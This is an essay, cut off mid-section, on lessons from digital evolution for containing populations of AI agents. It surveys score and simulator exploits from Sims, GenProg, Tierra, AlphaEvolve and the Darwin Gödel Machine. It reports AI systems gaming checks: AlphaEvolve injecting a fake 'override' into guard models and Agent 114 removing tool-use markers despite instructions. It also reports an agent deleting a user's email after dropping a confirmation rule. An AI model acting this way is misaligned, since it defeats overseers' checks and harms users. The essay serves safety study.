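# Lessons from digital evolution on containing open-ended populations of AI agents

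## Digital evolution, open-endedness and containment

Digital evolution is the copying, variation and selection of programs or other digital genomes in a computer. In a well-known case from 1994, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of connected blocks, each with a small neural network controlling its joints. Sims wanted creatures that could move across land, so the program scored each one by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, and the fastest had offspring. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand reports from the field, the early winners were tall, rigid creatures that fell over, turning the potential energy of their height into speed. Some also somersaulted to keep their speed up. To prevent this, Sims had to let every creature settle on the ground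 before scoring began.

The fall was an exploit, meaning a way to score well (or, in other systems, to reproduce) that satisfies the rules as implemented but defeats their purpose. AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as running code or sending email. Developers now improve some agents with much the same loop, so exploits can arise there too. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, agents modify their own code, a test scores the variants, and the successful changes carry over to later generations. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) also see a resemblance to evolution in a much larger effort, OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026. By its account, about 10,000 agents reached the solution in about 88 hours by exploring different approaches, sharing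 intermediate findings and building on the promising ones, then spent 17 hours formalizing and verifying it in the proof checker Lean.

Unlike AI agents, Sims's creatures could not read, plan or send each other messages, and anyone watching the screen could quickly see that they were falling. But a score that fails to measure what it was meant to is a problem for both, and it does more harm when the thing being scored can act outside a simulation.

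### Copying, variation and selection

Evolution needs three ingredients, and none of them depends on DNA. Something has to make copies, the copies have to vary, and the variations have to affect which individuals leave further copies. As Lehman and colleagues explain, software can supply each of these quite directly. Copying means duplicating a piece of data in memory, variation means changing some of it at random, and selection is whatever rule or circumstance decides which pieces of data the computer copies next. A toy version fits in a few lines:

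```
make 100 random strings of 20 binary digits
repeat 50 times:
    score each string by counting its 1s
    keep the 20 strings with the highest scores
    make 80 new strings: copy a random survivor,
        then flip each digit with a 1-in-20 chance
```

Long before the fiftieth round, the survivors will almost certainly all be strings of twenty 1s, although no line of the program writes such a string.

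Steady improvement depends on having all the ingredients. If the chance of a flip is zero, the best of the original 100 strings take over and then nothing changes. If survivors are chosen at random, the strings keep changing but in no particular direction. And if the program fills the 80 places with new random strings instead of copies, it relies on luck, because a random string of this length is all 1s only about once in a million tries.

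### Selection with and without a score

The scoring line in the toy program is a fitness function, an automatic score that the experimenter writes to determine which candidates reproduce. Lehman and colleagues compare this to horse breeding, where the breeder decides which animals to mate and the result reflects the breeder's goals. Engineers mostly use digital evolution this way. Someone who wants a robot to walk might score each candidate controller by how far the robot gets before it falls, then breed from the best.

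Selection can also work without a score. Converting the toy program to work this way means deleting the scoring line, replacing the strings with short programs that can copy themselves, and running them in a fixed amount of memory where new copies overwrite old ones. Programs that copy themselves faster or are harder to overwrite become more common, without anyone having to decide that either trait is desirable. Programs like these, which copy themselves with errors and compete for processor time or memory, are called digital organisms. The ecologist Tom Ray's Tierra was the pioneering system of this kind.

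Avida, which the physicist Christoph Adami built after seeing Ray's work, falls between the two. *Digital Evolution* (O'Neill, 2003) describes how an organism in Avida starts with only the ability to replicate, and gets extra processor time if it evolves the ability to perform certain logic functions. Adami likens this to microbes drawing energy from chemical reactions. The experimenters choose which functions to reward, so Avida involves some breeding, but an organism still has to copy itself to leave descendants.

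Another difference is what does the copying. In evolutionary robotics, where people evolve the controllers or bodies of robots, the experimenters design the replicator by hand, as *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* points out. The same is true of Sims's creatures, which could evolve to score better but not to copy themselves in a new way, because the copying code was not part of them. In a digital organism, the copying code is part of the genome, so it mutates along with everything else.

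The usual terms for the two settings in AI come from *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. In a breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection favors whatever copies itself and persists in an open environment. *Evolvable AI* also predicts that human control erodes in the ecosystem scenario, but that isn't part of the definition. A system enters the ecosystem scenario when it can replicate without anyone's permission and with heritable variation, meaning differences between individuals that pass to their copies or successors. This is not quite the same as lacking a fitness function, since a laboratory could run digital organisms without scoring them and still control their reproduction by switching off the computer.

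### Open-endedness

The toy program soon stops producing anything new, and anyone who reads its scoring line can predict where it will end up. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind position paper (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), defines an open-ended system as one that keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from. It also states this definition mathematically. The output counts as new if, however much of it the observer has studied, something harder to predict is still to come. The observer can learn from it if studying more of the past output makes later output easier to predict.

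A television showing random static fails the test of novelty. No two frames are the same, but once a viewer recognizes the static, later frames are no more surprising than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching the set to random channels, each switch may bring something new, but the viewer can't learn anything from the earlier channels that helps predict the next one.

Whether a system is open-ended depends partly on who is observing it. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that keeps designing aircraft. The designs may be new to a mouse, but it can't grasp the principles behind them. A student of aerospace engineering finds them both new and instructive. A superintelligent alien who already knows all about aircraft understands the designs but is never surprised by them. The machine is therefore open-ended only for the student. Open-endedness can also decline over time. AdA, a DeepMind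 agent trained on a huge family of simulated tasks, kept showing new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, use the term "directed search" for the standard approach in machine learning, in which researchers write down a formal objective and the computer adjusts a set of numbers to meet it. In open-ended search, the link between the incentive and the hoped-for result is much looser. For example, biological evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, and human intelligence was one of its many products.

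Still, a fixed goal doesn't rule out open-endedness. DeepMind's AlphaGo trained throughout to win at Go, and Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended within that one game because its successive versions kept playing in ways that human experts found new and could learn from. It trained by playing against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did. The toy program has a goal it can reach once and for all, so it stops.

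Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI would have to be open-ended, because it would have to make discoveries that are in nobody's data, and a model trained on a fixed body of data can't go on being novel to an observer who has mastered that data. A superhuman system would need to propose ideas, test them and revise them, roughly as scientists do. Ecoffet and colleagues give a more practical reason for wanting open-endedness in AI, which is that people are bad at predicting which lines of research will succeed. The potential of deep neural networks was unclear to AI researchers for many years, and a search limited to what already looked good might have dropped them. Both papers also accept that if a system is valuable because it produces what its designers did not foresee, they will find it hard to say beforehand that everything it produces will be safe.

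### Three meanings of containment

Containment means keeping a system's code, actions and effects within limits set in advance. People also use the word for each of these separately, and a system can be contained in one sense but not another.

Containment of code means that a program stays on its host, the machine or enclosing software where somebody put it. Digital organisms usually live in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and can use only the instructions it provides. If none of those instructions can open a file or a network connection, an organism has no obvious way out, however it mutates. Containment of behaviour means that the system acts within set limits, such as a maximum copying rate or a rule that it must ask before deleting anything. Containment of effects means that the results in the world, such as data lost, money spent or people harmed, stay within set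 limits.

An AI agent's behaviour can escape control even when its code remains contained. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) describes an incident with OpenClaw, an agent that acts on a user's behalf. A user had instructed it to confirm before acting, but when its working memory filled up, the mechanism that condenses older material discarded that instruction. The agent carried on with its task and began deleting the user's email, and the user could not stop it remotely. There was no attack, and the account does not mention the agent being copied to another machine. A perfect barrier around the code would not have helped, because the agent already had access to the inbox. The agent was deleting real messages, so containment of effects failed too.

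Either of those last two can happen without the other. Charles Ofria, who helped to design Avida, once tested every mutant in isolation to try to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication, but organisms evolved that halted their replication during the test. They broke a limit on behaviour, but the damage was confined to the experiment. Conversely, in a flash crash, feedback between trading programs can send prices plunging even if every program places only the orders it is allowed to place.

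### When a set of agents evolves

An agent population is many AI agents that interact and may copy, modify or imitate one another. It evolves only if its agents differ in ways that their copies or successors inherit, and those differences affect which agents leave copies. Many agent populations don't meet these conditions.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes about the simplest population of language-model agents that meets these conditions. Twenty agents, all running the same model, answer arithmetic problems for simulated money. They differ only in their system prompts, the standing instructions each receives. When an agent goes bankrupt, the experimenters' software replaces it with a new one, whose prompt is a reworded copy of one from the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learn that they are in a market or that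 they can go bankrupt, so selection here requires no wish to survive. This is a breeder scenario, because the experimenters set the payment rules and their software does all the copying.

The experiment also included a version without selection, in which the software removed two agents at random each round and copied the prompt of a random member of the population. Prompts passed from parent to offspring and varied, but nothing about an agent affected its chance of leaving copies. The prompts could still drift in a consistent direction if the model that reworded them was biased toward certain wordings. So a change in a population over time is not enough to show that selection caused it.

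Exact copying doesn't produce evolution either. A thousand identical copies of one agent may behave differently, because language models choose their words partly at random, but selection can't make them evolve if the next copies don't inherit any of those differences. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) argues that a model that copies itself perfectly can't evolve because it leaves no variation. Research on AI self-replication has mostly concerned the copying of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An agent that copied its weights to an outside server would break containment of code, but that alone wouldn't mean it had started to evolve.

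*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a single ordinary training run as development, more like the growth of one organism than the evolution of a population. Whole models can still form an evolving population, even though no single model copies itself, if developers build new models from existing ones, the new models inherit some of the differences between them, and the better performers have more descendants.

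In the Navier–Stokes effort, as Lo and Zhao describe it, the agents passed on findings and approaches. This is selection among ideas. It becomes evolution of the agents only if what an agent picks up persists in its successors and affects how many successors it has. Persistence is easy to arrange for AI agents, because a successor can receive its predecessor's notes. Lo and Zhao call the inheritance of learned improvements Lamarckian, after the pre-Darwinian theory that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. In their model, this inheritance removes the need to wait for a rare, well-adapted type to spread.

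Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, turn these conditions into things an auditor could look for. They ask whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one instance to the next, whether it has a way to alter them, and whether anything, such as benchmark scores or market performance, favours some versions over others. Their fifth item is access to resources such as browsers, cloud services and robots. Evolution doesn't require this access, since digital organisms have evolved for decades without it, but it strongly affects how much damage an evolving population could do.

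## Case reports of evolved programs exploiting scores, simulators and hardware

Sims's falling creatures are one of 32 anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues compiled because nobody had collected such stories before. Researchers mostly shared them in conversation and at conferences, and some were lost when the people who remembered them retired. The organisers sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose what they describe as the "greatest hits". The people behind the chosen submissions became co-authors, so the accounts are largely first-hand.

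The 32 anecdotes, not all of which are exploits, fall into four categories. In one, the fitness function measured something other than what the experimenter wanted. In another, candidates took advantage of bugs in software or hardware. The other two cover solutions that were better than anyone expected and results that resemble something in biology, such as the parasites of Tierra.

Few of these cases were on record, partly because of how academic papers are written. A paper normally describes the final, successful experiment as if it had been the only one, and leaves out exploits that the researchers fixed along the way.

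### Exploits of the score

Peter Krcah wanted to breed simulated creatures that could jump. The first fitness function scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. This mostly produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but it occasionally produced towers that did not move but whose centre of gravity was high from the start.

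Krcah then changed the score to measure how high the block that started closest to the ground rose. A motionless tower scores nothing under this rule because its lowest block stays where it is. Yet some of the new creatures were again extremely tall, and their jumps scored nearly ten times better. Each was a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and somersaulted, which swung the foot high into the air. A body that tips over like this can raise its foot by roughly its own height, so the second score still favoured tall bodies.

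Either score would adequately define jumping for animals of a fixed size. But Krcah's creatures could evolve new bodies as well as new movements, and neither score was adjusted for changes in body.

GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software, ran into the same sort of trouble with tests that people had written for other people. GenProg makes many variants of a faulty program and breeds from those that pass the most tests. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers, the tests measured whether the output was in order. A check of this kind might look like this:

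```
for each pair of neighbours (a, b) in the output:
    if a is greater than b: fail
otherwise: pass
```

When used to fix a sorting routine, GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. The program passed because the test only compared neighbouring numbers, and an empty list has none. A complete test would also check that the output contains the same numbers as the input, but a human programmer fixing the routine would be unlikely to discard them.

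In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched a target stored in a text file. After several generations, many programs received perfect scores at once, although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the target files when it ran, and without those files the scoring code gave full marks to every program. In a third project, researchers limited each program's processor time to stop any from running endlessly. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which never reached the limit because a sleeping program does no computation.

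Of these cases, the one with the deleted files is closest to a problem that a population of AI agents might have, because the candidates shared an environment. One program's action raised the scores of programs that had inherited nothing from it. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the whole population had suddenly improved.

Evolved programs can also exploit patterns in how training data is presented. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that learned during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. They changed which objects were edible every generation so that evolution could not build the answer into the networks. The best networks had almost no internal connections and ignored most of their inputs. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could do well by doing the opposite of what its last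 reward indicated. The trick stopped working once they randomized the order.

A score sometimes omits requirements that any expert would take for granted. An evolved optical design met every formal requirement and performed twice as well as two families of solutions that an earlier study had identified as probably optimal, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer describes using a standard geological criterion to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of explosions. The inferred layouts scored very well, but a geologist found that they were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks that nobody with even slight experience of seismic data would accept.

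### Exploits of the simulator

Even a correct fitness function can reward nonsense if the simulation is faulty. When Sims evolved swimmers, the simulator advanced time in small steps using Euler's method, which assumes that velocity and acceleration stay constant during each step. The resulting error is tiny for slow movements but can add energy with no physical source when movements are fast.

A weight on a frictionless spring shows how quickly this error grows. Its energy should stay constant, but under Euler's method every step multiplies it by 1 + (ωΔt)², where Δt is the length of the step in seconds and ω is the speed of the oscillation in radians per second. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a slow weight with ω = 1 gains about 1% in energy over one simulated second, too little to notice. A weight with ω = 20, or about three bounces per second, ends that second with about fifty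 times the energy it started with. Fast movement also let integration errors build up in Sims's creatures. Some evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the energy this added drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

Sims's jumpers exploited a separate bug in the collision code. If two parts of the same body touched at their corners in a certain way, the error threw the creature into the air. After Sims patched these faults, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

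Nick Cheney and colleagues found a subtler exploit while evolving soft robots made of small simulated cells. To save computing time, their simulator adjusted the length of its time steps to each robot. It used shorter steps for bodies with more cells, on the assumption that they were less stable. Robots then evolved with only a few cells, which gave them long steps. During a long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator registered a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells upwards, which added energy and made the robot vibrate across the floor. The robots' bodies determined how accurately they were simulated, and the least accurate simulation gave the best score. To prevent this, Cheney's team had to increase the damping on contact with the ground, raise the minimum body size and change the rule for choosing the time step.

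In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft that land on a carrier. The plane hooks a cable, and the software sets the braking force on the two drums that hold the cable. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. They braked so hard that the force exceeded the largest number the computer could store and rolled over to zero, like a mileage counter passing its last digit. The simulator therefore sometimes recorded no stress on the plane, the cable or the pilot, although such forces would have torn a real aircraft apart.

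The same year, students in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could name squares extremely far away. Versions that opened with such a move won many games because the other programs expanded their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. This strategy could evolve without the network having any understanding of its opponents' memory, because selection favoured whatever led to wins.

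People can miss bugs like this for decades. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved a player for the Atari game Q*bert. The player found a sequence of moves that made the platforms blink and kept adding points without advancing the game to the next level. This raised the record score for such systems from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, had not known about the bug.

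Two cases involving simulated robot arms show that removing a component doesn't necessarily remove the ability it provided. In one, researchers disabled an arm's gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push a small box around. The search found movements that struck the box against the gripper hard enough to force the gripper open, and the arm then held the box firmly and carried it. In the other, a fault in a modified simulator had switched off an arm's main motor. The arm still reached its targets by turning its elbow slowly one way and whipping it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot. Taking away one of an agent's tools may therefore fail to contain its behaviour.

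### Circuits that used their surroundings

Testing candidates on real hardware avoids flaws in a simulator. Adrian Thompson did this with a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections software can rearrange. He wanted a circuit that could distinguish a high-frequency square wave (a signal that switches sharply between two levels) from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations, a circuit could tell them apart perfectly.

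Thompson found that the circuit worked only at the temperatures found in the laboratory and relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that particular chip. He also disabled all the elements that had no connection to the main circuit, assuming they did nothing, and performance got worse. The isolated elements had apparently been influencing the rest through some kind of electromagnetic coupling.

Lehman and colleagues classify Thompson's circuit as a solution that went beyond what people expected, not as a bug. Calling it cheating would be misleading, since it did the task Thompson had set.

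Whether it counts as an exploit depends on what the circuit was for. It worked fine as a detector on that chip in that room, but would have failed as a design to copy onto other chips. The score couldn't reflect this because every test used the same chip in the same room.

Jon Bird and Paul Layzell of the University of Sussex reported a related case in 2002. They were trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal, from transistors on a reconfigurable board. They scored circuits on their output, regardless of where the signal came from. One evolved circuit produced an oscillating signal by working as a radio receiver, using the circuit board's tracks as an aerial and amplifying signals from nearby computers.

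This could not have happened in a simulator unless someone had programmed radio waves into it. A simulated candidate can use only what the simulator contains, including the bugs, while a physical one can use anything in the room that affects it, and nobody can list all of those things in advance. Thompson did not account for temperature and stray coupling, nor Bird and Layzell for radio. Real hardware therefore removes exploits of simulator bugs but adds exploits of the physical surroundings, which are arguably harder to prevent.

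### When a language model writes the variations

All of these cases relied on random changes. In newer systems, a language model reads a promising program and writes a modified version, so the variations are far more likely to work and can draw on information from the model's training. But people still define the score, and candidate programs have continued to exploit it.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, is the best-documented example. It keeps a population of programs, shows some of the better ones to a language model, and asks for improvements. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, then runs and scores each new program. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tested the system on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). They mostly had it evolve search procedures, each of which had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best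 mathematical object it could. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of the problems and equalled it for 36.

Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the set-up instead of solving the problem. Terence Tao, a mathematician on the team, wrote in the blog post *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve was extremely good at finding exploits in the checking code. Some candidates were degenerate solutions, and others benefited from scoring that was too lenient on approximate answers.

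The clearest case was the first problem the team attempted, which was to find how strongly a function f can overlap with shifted copies of itself. For each shift t between 0 and 1, the computer calculates the integral of f(x)f(x+t). It then divides the smallest result by the square of the function's total size. Mathematicians had proved that this ratio can't exceed 0.411. But a computer often estimates an integral by sampling a function at a limited number of points, and a sufficiently jagged function can behave quite differently between them. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always arrived at a highly irregular one that got an impossibly high score.

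Georgiev and colleagues attribute this to their inexperience. They write that if they tried again, they would allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width, as they did for similar problems where the system improved the known bounds. The integrals of a step function reduce to finite sums, so the system would have nothing to exploit between the sample points. This change would rule out the whole class of functions that the check cannot measure properly, whereas Krcah adjusted the score to deal with one unwanted body shape.

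The team checked results more carefully in several of their other problems. For a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, they compared a fast checker that used rounded arithmetic with a slower one that used exact fractions. They call the fast one "leaky". When they searched for ways to pack spheres around a central sphere, the score accepted tiny overlaps, but they then proved that an exact arrangement existed nearby. For a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that fits around corners in a corridor, they avoided standard geometry software because its errors built up in ways that were hard to control. Their own code counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor, so any error it made would lower the score.

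A score can also override the prompt's instructions. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaEvolve was prompted for a construction that worked for a grid of any size, but the evaluator tested only perfect-square sizes. AlphaEvolve found the best possible construction for every perfect square, but one such program performed inconsistently at other sizes. Selection on perfect squares should be expected to produce this result whatever the instructions were, so it isn't evidence of cheating.

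### Checkers that are themselves language models

Georgiev and colleagues let evolved programs send questions to other language models. In one game, a program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. It earned 1,000 units of play money for a correct answer, paid 1 unit to see the function's value at a point, and paid 10 to ask a simple question of an "oracle", a model given the function and instructions never to reveal it. Each program faced about a hundred functions, so scoring it took hundreds of calls to the oracle, and the team could afford only a very cheap model.

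At first the programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Then programs evolved whose questions sometimes led the oracle to repeat the formula in its answer. After that, the best programs were those that got the oracle to do this fastest. The team then accepted only "yes" or "no" from the oracle and treated any other reply as "yes". This limited how much a single reply could leak, but the cheap model often answered wrongly. The resulting programs beat those that couldn't use language models, but were less reliable than the team had hoped.

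A second game used a logic puzzle in which three guards stand before three doors that hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third is truthful only about a particular door. A player may ask two yes-or-no questions before choosing. Opening a door at random earns $70 on average. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should win $110 every time, but it averaged $83 because the cheap language models playing the guards couldn't reliably follow questions about what they would say if asked something else.

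AlphaEvolve wrote in its notes that the guards were the bottleneck. It tried clearer wordings, which raised the average to $94. It then proposed prompt injection there, meaning text that gets a language model to abandon its instructions, and described this as attacking the framework of the simulation instead of playing by the rules of the puzzle. In later questions, it told the guard that there had been a system error or an override and that the guard should answer truthfully. The last of these questions earned the full $110.

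How bad this was is debatable. The honest strategy deserved $110, and the programs lost money only because the guards played their parts badly. Still, the method would have worked just as well for a program with no valid strategy, because a guard that tells the truth makes the puzzle trivial. This case also differs from the older ones because the system described the exploit in writing before trying it. Nothing in the tic-tac-toe network represented the idea of crashing an opponent. Written plans give overseers something to read, at least when the notes are accurate, but a search that can plan exploits doesn't have to find them by chance.

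### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the AlphaEvolve experiments, the evolving programs were separate from the code that scored them. The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents that rewrite their own code, which can give them access to parts of the system that measures their performance. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes starting with one simple agent built on an existing language model. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent read its own performance logs, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. If the modified agent still ran and could edit code, it joined the archive. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

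Most of that gain seems to be genuine. Zhang and colleagues tested the best agent from the SWE-bench run on Polyglot, a different coding test that had played no part in its evolution. It solved 28.9% of the tasks, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. An agent that had only found a loophole in SWE-bench would be unlikely to do better on Polyglot.

The exploit came in a separate experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues wanted agents that prevented the underlying model from faking tool use. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and plausible test results as ordinary text without running anything. To detect this, the researchers' code inserted special markers into the log whenever an agent really used a tool. If the model produced those markers in its own text, it was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 1 on each task for showing no such imitation,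 and up to 2 if it also used tools every time it called the model.

In a run of 150 rounds, Agent 96 scored 1.67, and its lineage included real improvements, such as better records of tool use and a step that removed invented results from the output. Agent 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, one of which removed the markers from the log despite an instruction not to change them. The detector then found nothing because there were no markers to copy, but the underlying problem remained.

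The edit looks harmless. It replaces the markers with a tidier data format, and its comments describe it that way. The detection code was hidden from the agents, so it isn't clear whether the model knew how the change would affect the score. The agent ranked first by score and stayed in the archive, and it would have done so whether the edit was a deliberate trick or careless tidying that broke an instruction.

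Zhang and colleagues report that this kind of gaming happened more often when agents could see the detection code, but they give no figures. Hiding the code reduced the gaming but didn't end it, because the markers still had to pass through code that the agents could edit. Recording tool use somewhere the agents could not write would be more secure. The experiments also used isolated environments, time limits and a full record of which agent descended from which, among other protections. Isolation limited what the agents could do to the host computer but didn't affect whether their scores were genuine. The record of descent let the researchers trace the perfect score to a particular edit.

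In this version, agents could not change the process that selected parents and maintained the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems with fewer such restrictions, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. That does not automatically give agents control over their scores, but it leaves designers fewer fixed parts to rely on.

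### What the reports can and can't establish

These reports are strong evidence that exploits happen. The witnesses were usually the experimenters, who worked out the mechanism instead of just noting a strange result. In several cases they also tested their explanation by changing something. Randomizing the order of food and poison ended the alternating trick, and disabling Thompson's unconnected elements made the circuit worse. The collection represents the work of more than 50 researchers, and its exploits come from many separate projects, so one careless laboratory or one bad algorithm is unlikely to explain them all.

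These case reports are weak evidence of how often exploits happen. Contributors sent in their most surprising stories, and the organisers picked about a third of them. Nobody knows how many experiments ran without incident in the same period. Lehman and colleagues think that a mismatch between what people meant to select for and what they actually selected for is probably the most common way that digital evolution surprises its users. Their opinion is informed by long experience, but they haven't measured this, and they suggest a survey of practitioners as future work.

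Selecting for surprise makes exploits look more common than they are, but underreporting makes them look rarer, because researchers fix many exploits without mentioning them and can't report those they never notice. An evolved controller that gains 3% from a rounding error would probably look like a slightly better controller. The collection therefore probably over-represents spectacular exploits, which are also the easiest to catch.

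The AlphaEvolve work comes closer to providing a denominator, because Georgiev and colleagues set out to report every problem they tried, including failures and brief attempts, but they don't count how many of the 67 involved an exploit. They do report that the irregular functions *always* turned up eventually on that first problem, which may be their most useful remark about frequency. If a checker has a loophole that the search can reach, and exploiting it scores higher than legitimate solutions, a long enough search may be close to certain to find it. The rate of exploits would then depend mostly on the checker and the length of the search, and an average across unrelated experiments would be a poor guide to the next one.

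### Patching, and what it depends on

Researchers dealt with most of these exploits by finding the fault, patching it and running the search again, which was often enough. GenProg produced properly repaired programs after researchers changed the scores or banned certain behaviour, and Sims's creatures evolved legitimate ways to move.

Sometimes patching one exploit only led to another. William Punch worked with physicists to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using their well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space, where the model gave a very low energy. The physicists patched the model to forbid this, but the next results also had very low energies and violated a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration. Ofria also went through several rounds when trying to stop digital organisms from hiding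 their replication speed from a test.

A patch can succeed while leaving some loopholes open, as long as the search being used would find a real solution more easily than it would find them. This may be why Sims's patches worked and the physicists' did not. There are many ways for a creature to swim, but a new low-energy form of carbon might be very hard to find, and the faults in the physicists' model were easy to find by comparison. The same reasoning suggests that patches good enough against random mutation could fail against a language model that can read the checking code, though I know of no experiment that tests this directly.

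Someone has to notice an exploit before anyone can patch it, and the score won't reveal it because an exploit scores well. People usually noticed because something looked absurd. Feldt became suspicious because the brakes were nearly perfect almost at once. Krcah spotted the problem by watching the creatures move, and it took a geologist to see that Schoenauer's rock layouts were impossible. Researchers discovered the arm with the disabled motor because evolution was taking five times as long as before.

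Real discoveries can also look absurd, so absurdity is not a reliable sign of an exploit. Babak Hodjat once evolved a solution to a signal-routing problem that seemed to contain too few rules to work. The experimenters assumed they had a bug and tested the solution on every possible input, and it passed every test. It had saved space by using the order in which the system evaluated its rules. When Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve on an inequality about the roots of polynomials, its results contradicted the answer they believed was correct, and the mistake turned out to be in their own analysis. In both cases, a check that did not depend on the original score could settle the question. Without such a check, it is hard to tell a real discovery from an exploit, and this problem will recur in a system built to produce surprises.

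Mathematics is unusually well placed to catch exploited scores because its results must also be proved. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a later study that used AlphaEvolve, relies on mathematicians to design checkers whose scores reflect the intended mathematics, and then to prove theorems from the experimental results. A false construction that gets past the checker should fail at the proof. Claims that an agent will be helpful, or that it will leave other people's files alone, have no equivalent second check.

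Patching also relied on mistakes doing little harm. The program that deleted GenProg's target files destroyed some test data, which the researchers could presumably restore, and Feldt's software was never used to stop a real plane. Researchers learned of each exploit when it first occurred, and lost only an afternoon or a few weeks of work. Finding a fault afterwards is of limited use if the first occurrence does serious damage.

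Finally, the researchers controlled every copy of every candidate, so they could throw out a population full of exploiters, correct the fault and rerun the search. This is a feature of the breeder scenario. In an ecosystem scenario, a patch would have to reach a population that was still running and copying itself, and only the variants it failed to stop would leave descendants.

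## Self-copying programs left to evolve on their own

Tom Ray built Tierra to see how self-copying programs would evolve if nobody scored them. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) argues that breeding toward a chosen goal can never be as creative as natural selection, because freely evolving programs will find ways to exploit each other that no designer would think of. Ray expected to spend years redesigning the system before it produced such behavior, but *How I created life in a virtual universe* (Ray, 1993) reports that it did so in the first run, on the night of 3 January 1990.

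### How Tierra works

Tierra is a virtual machine with a shared memory that holds 60,000 instructions. Each program occupies a block of this memory and has its own simulated processor. The processors take turns running a few instructions each. To reproduce, a program reserves a second block, copies itself there one instruction at a time and splits off the copy, which gets its own processor. Only a block's owner can write to it, but any program can read or run code anywhere in memory.

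The copying is deliberately unreliable. Tierra flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. It also flips bits elsewhere in memory at a lower rate, and sometimes makes a small error when carrying out an instruction, such as adding two instead of one.

When the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs. New programs join the bottom of a queue, and the reaper always removes the one at the top. A program moves up as those above it are removed, and moves up faster if it makes errors, so the reaper mostly removes the oldest and most error-prone programs.

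Ray also had to stop random changes from breaking almost every program. Ordinary machine code refers to other code by its numerical position in memory, and a random change to that number usually leads somewhere useless. In Tierra, an instruction carries a short pattern of 0s and 1s, and the processor looks for the nearest opposite pattern in memory. A jump followed by 0001, for example, leads to the nearest 1110. Ray took this idea, called addressing by template, from the way molecules find each other by fitting together. The patterns work as labels, and the processor doesn't check which program a label belongs to.

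### The life of a parasite

Ray started each world with a single hand-written program of 80 instructions, the ancestor. In outline, it looks like this:

```
label 1111: start
    find the start and end labels, subtract to get own length
    repeat forever:
        reserve a block of that length
        call the routine labelled 1100
        split off the finished copy
label 1100: copying routine
    copy one instruction at a time, then return to the caller
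label 1110: end
```

Flipping one bit can turn the label 1100 into 1110, the end label. A program with this mutation finds the wrong label when it searches for its end, and calculates its length as 45. It therefore copies only its first 45 instructions, so its offspring has no copying routine.

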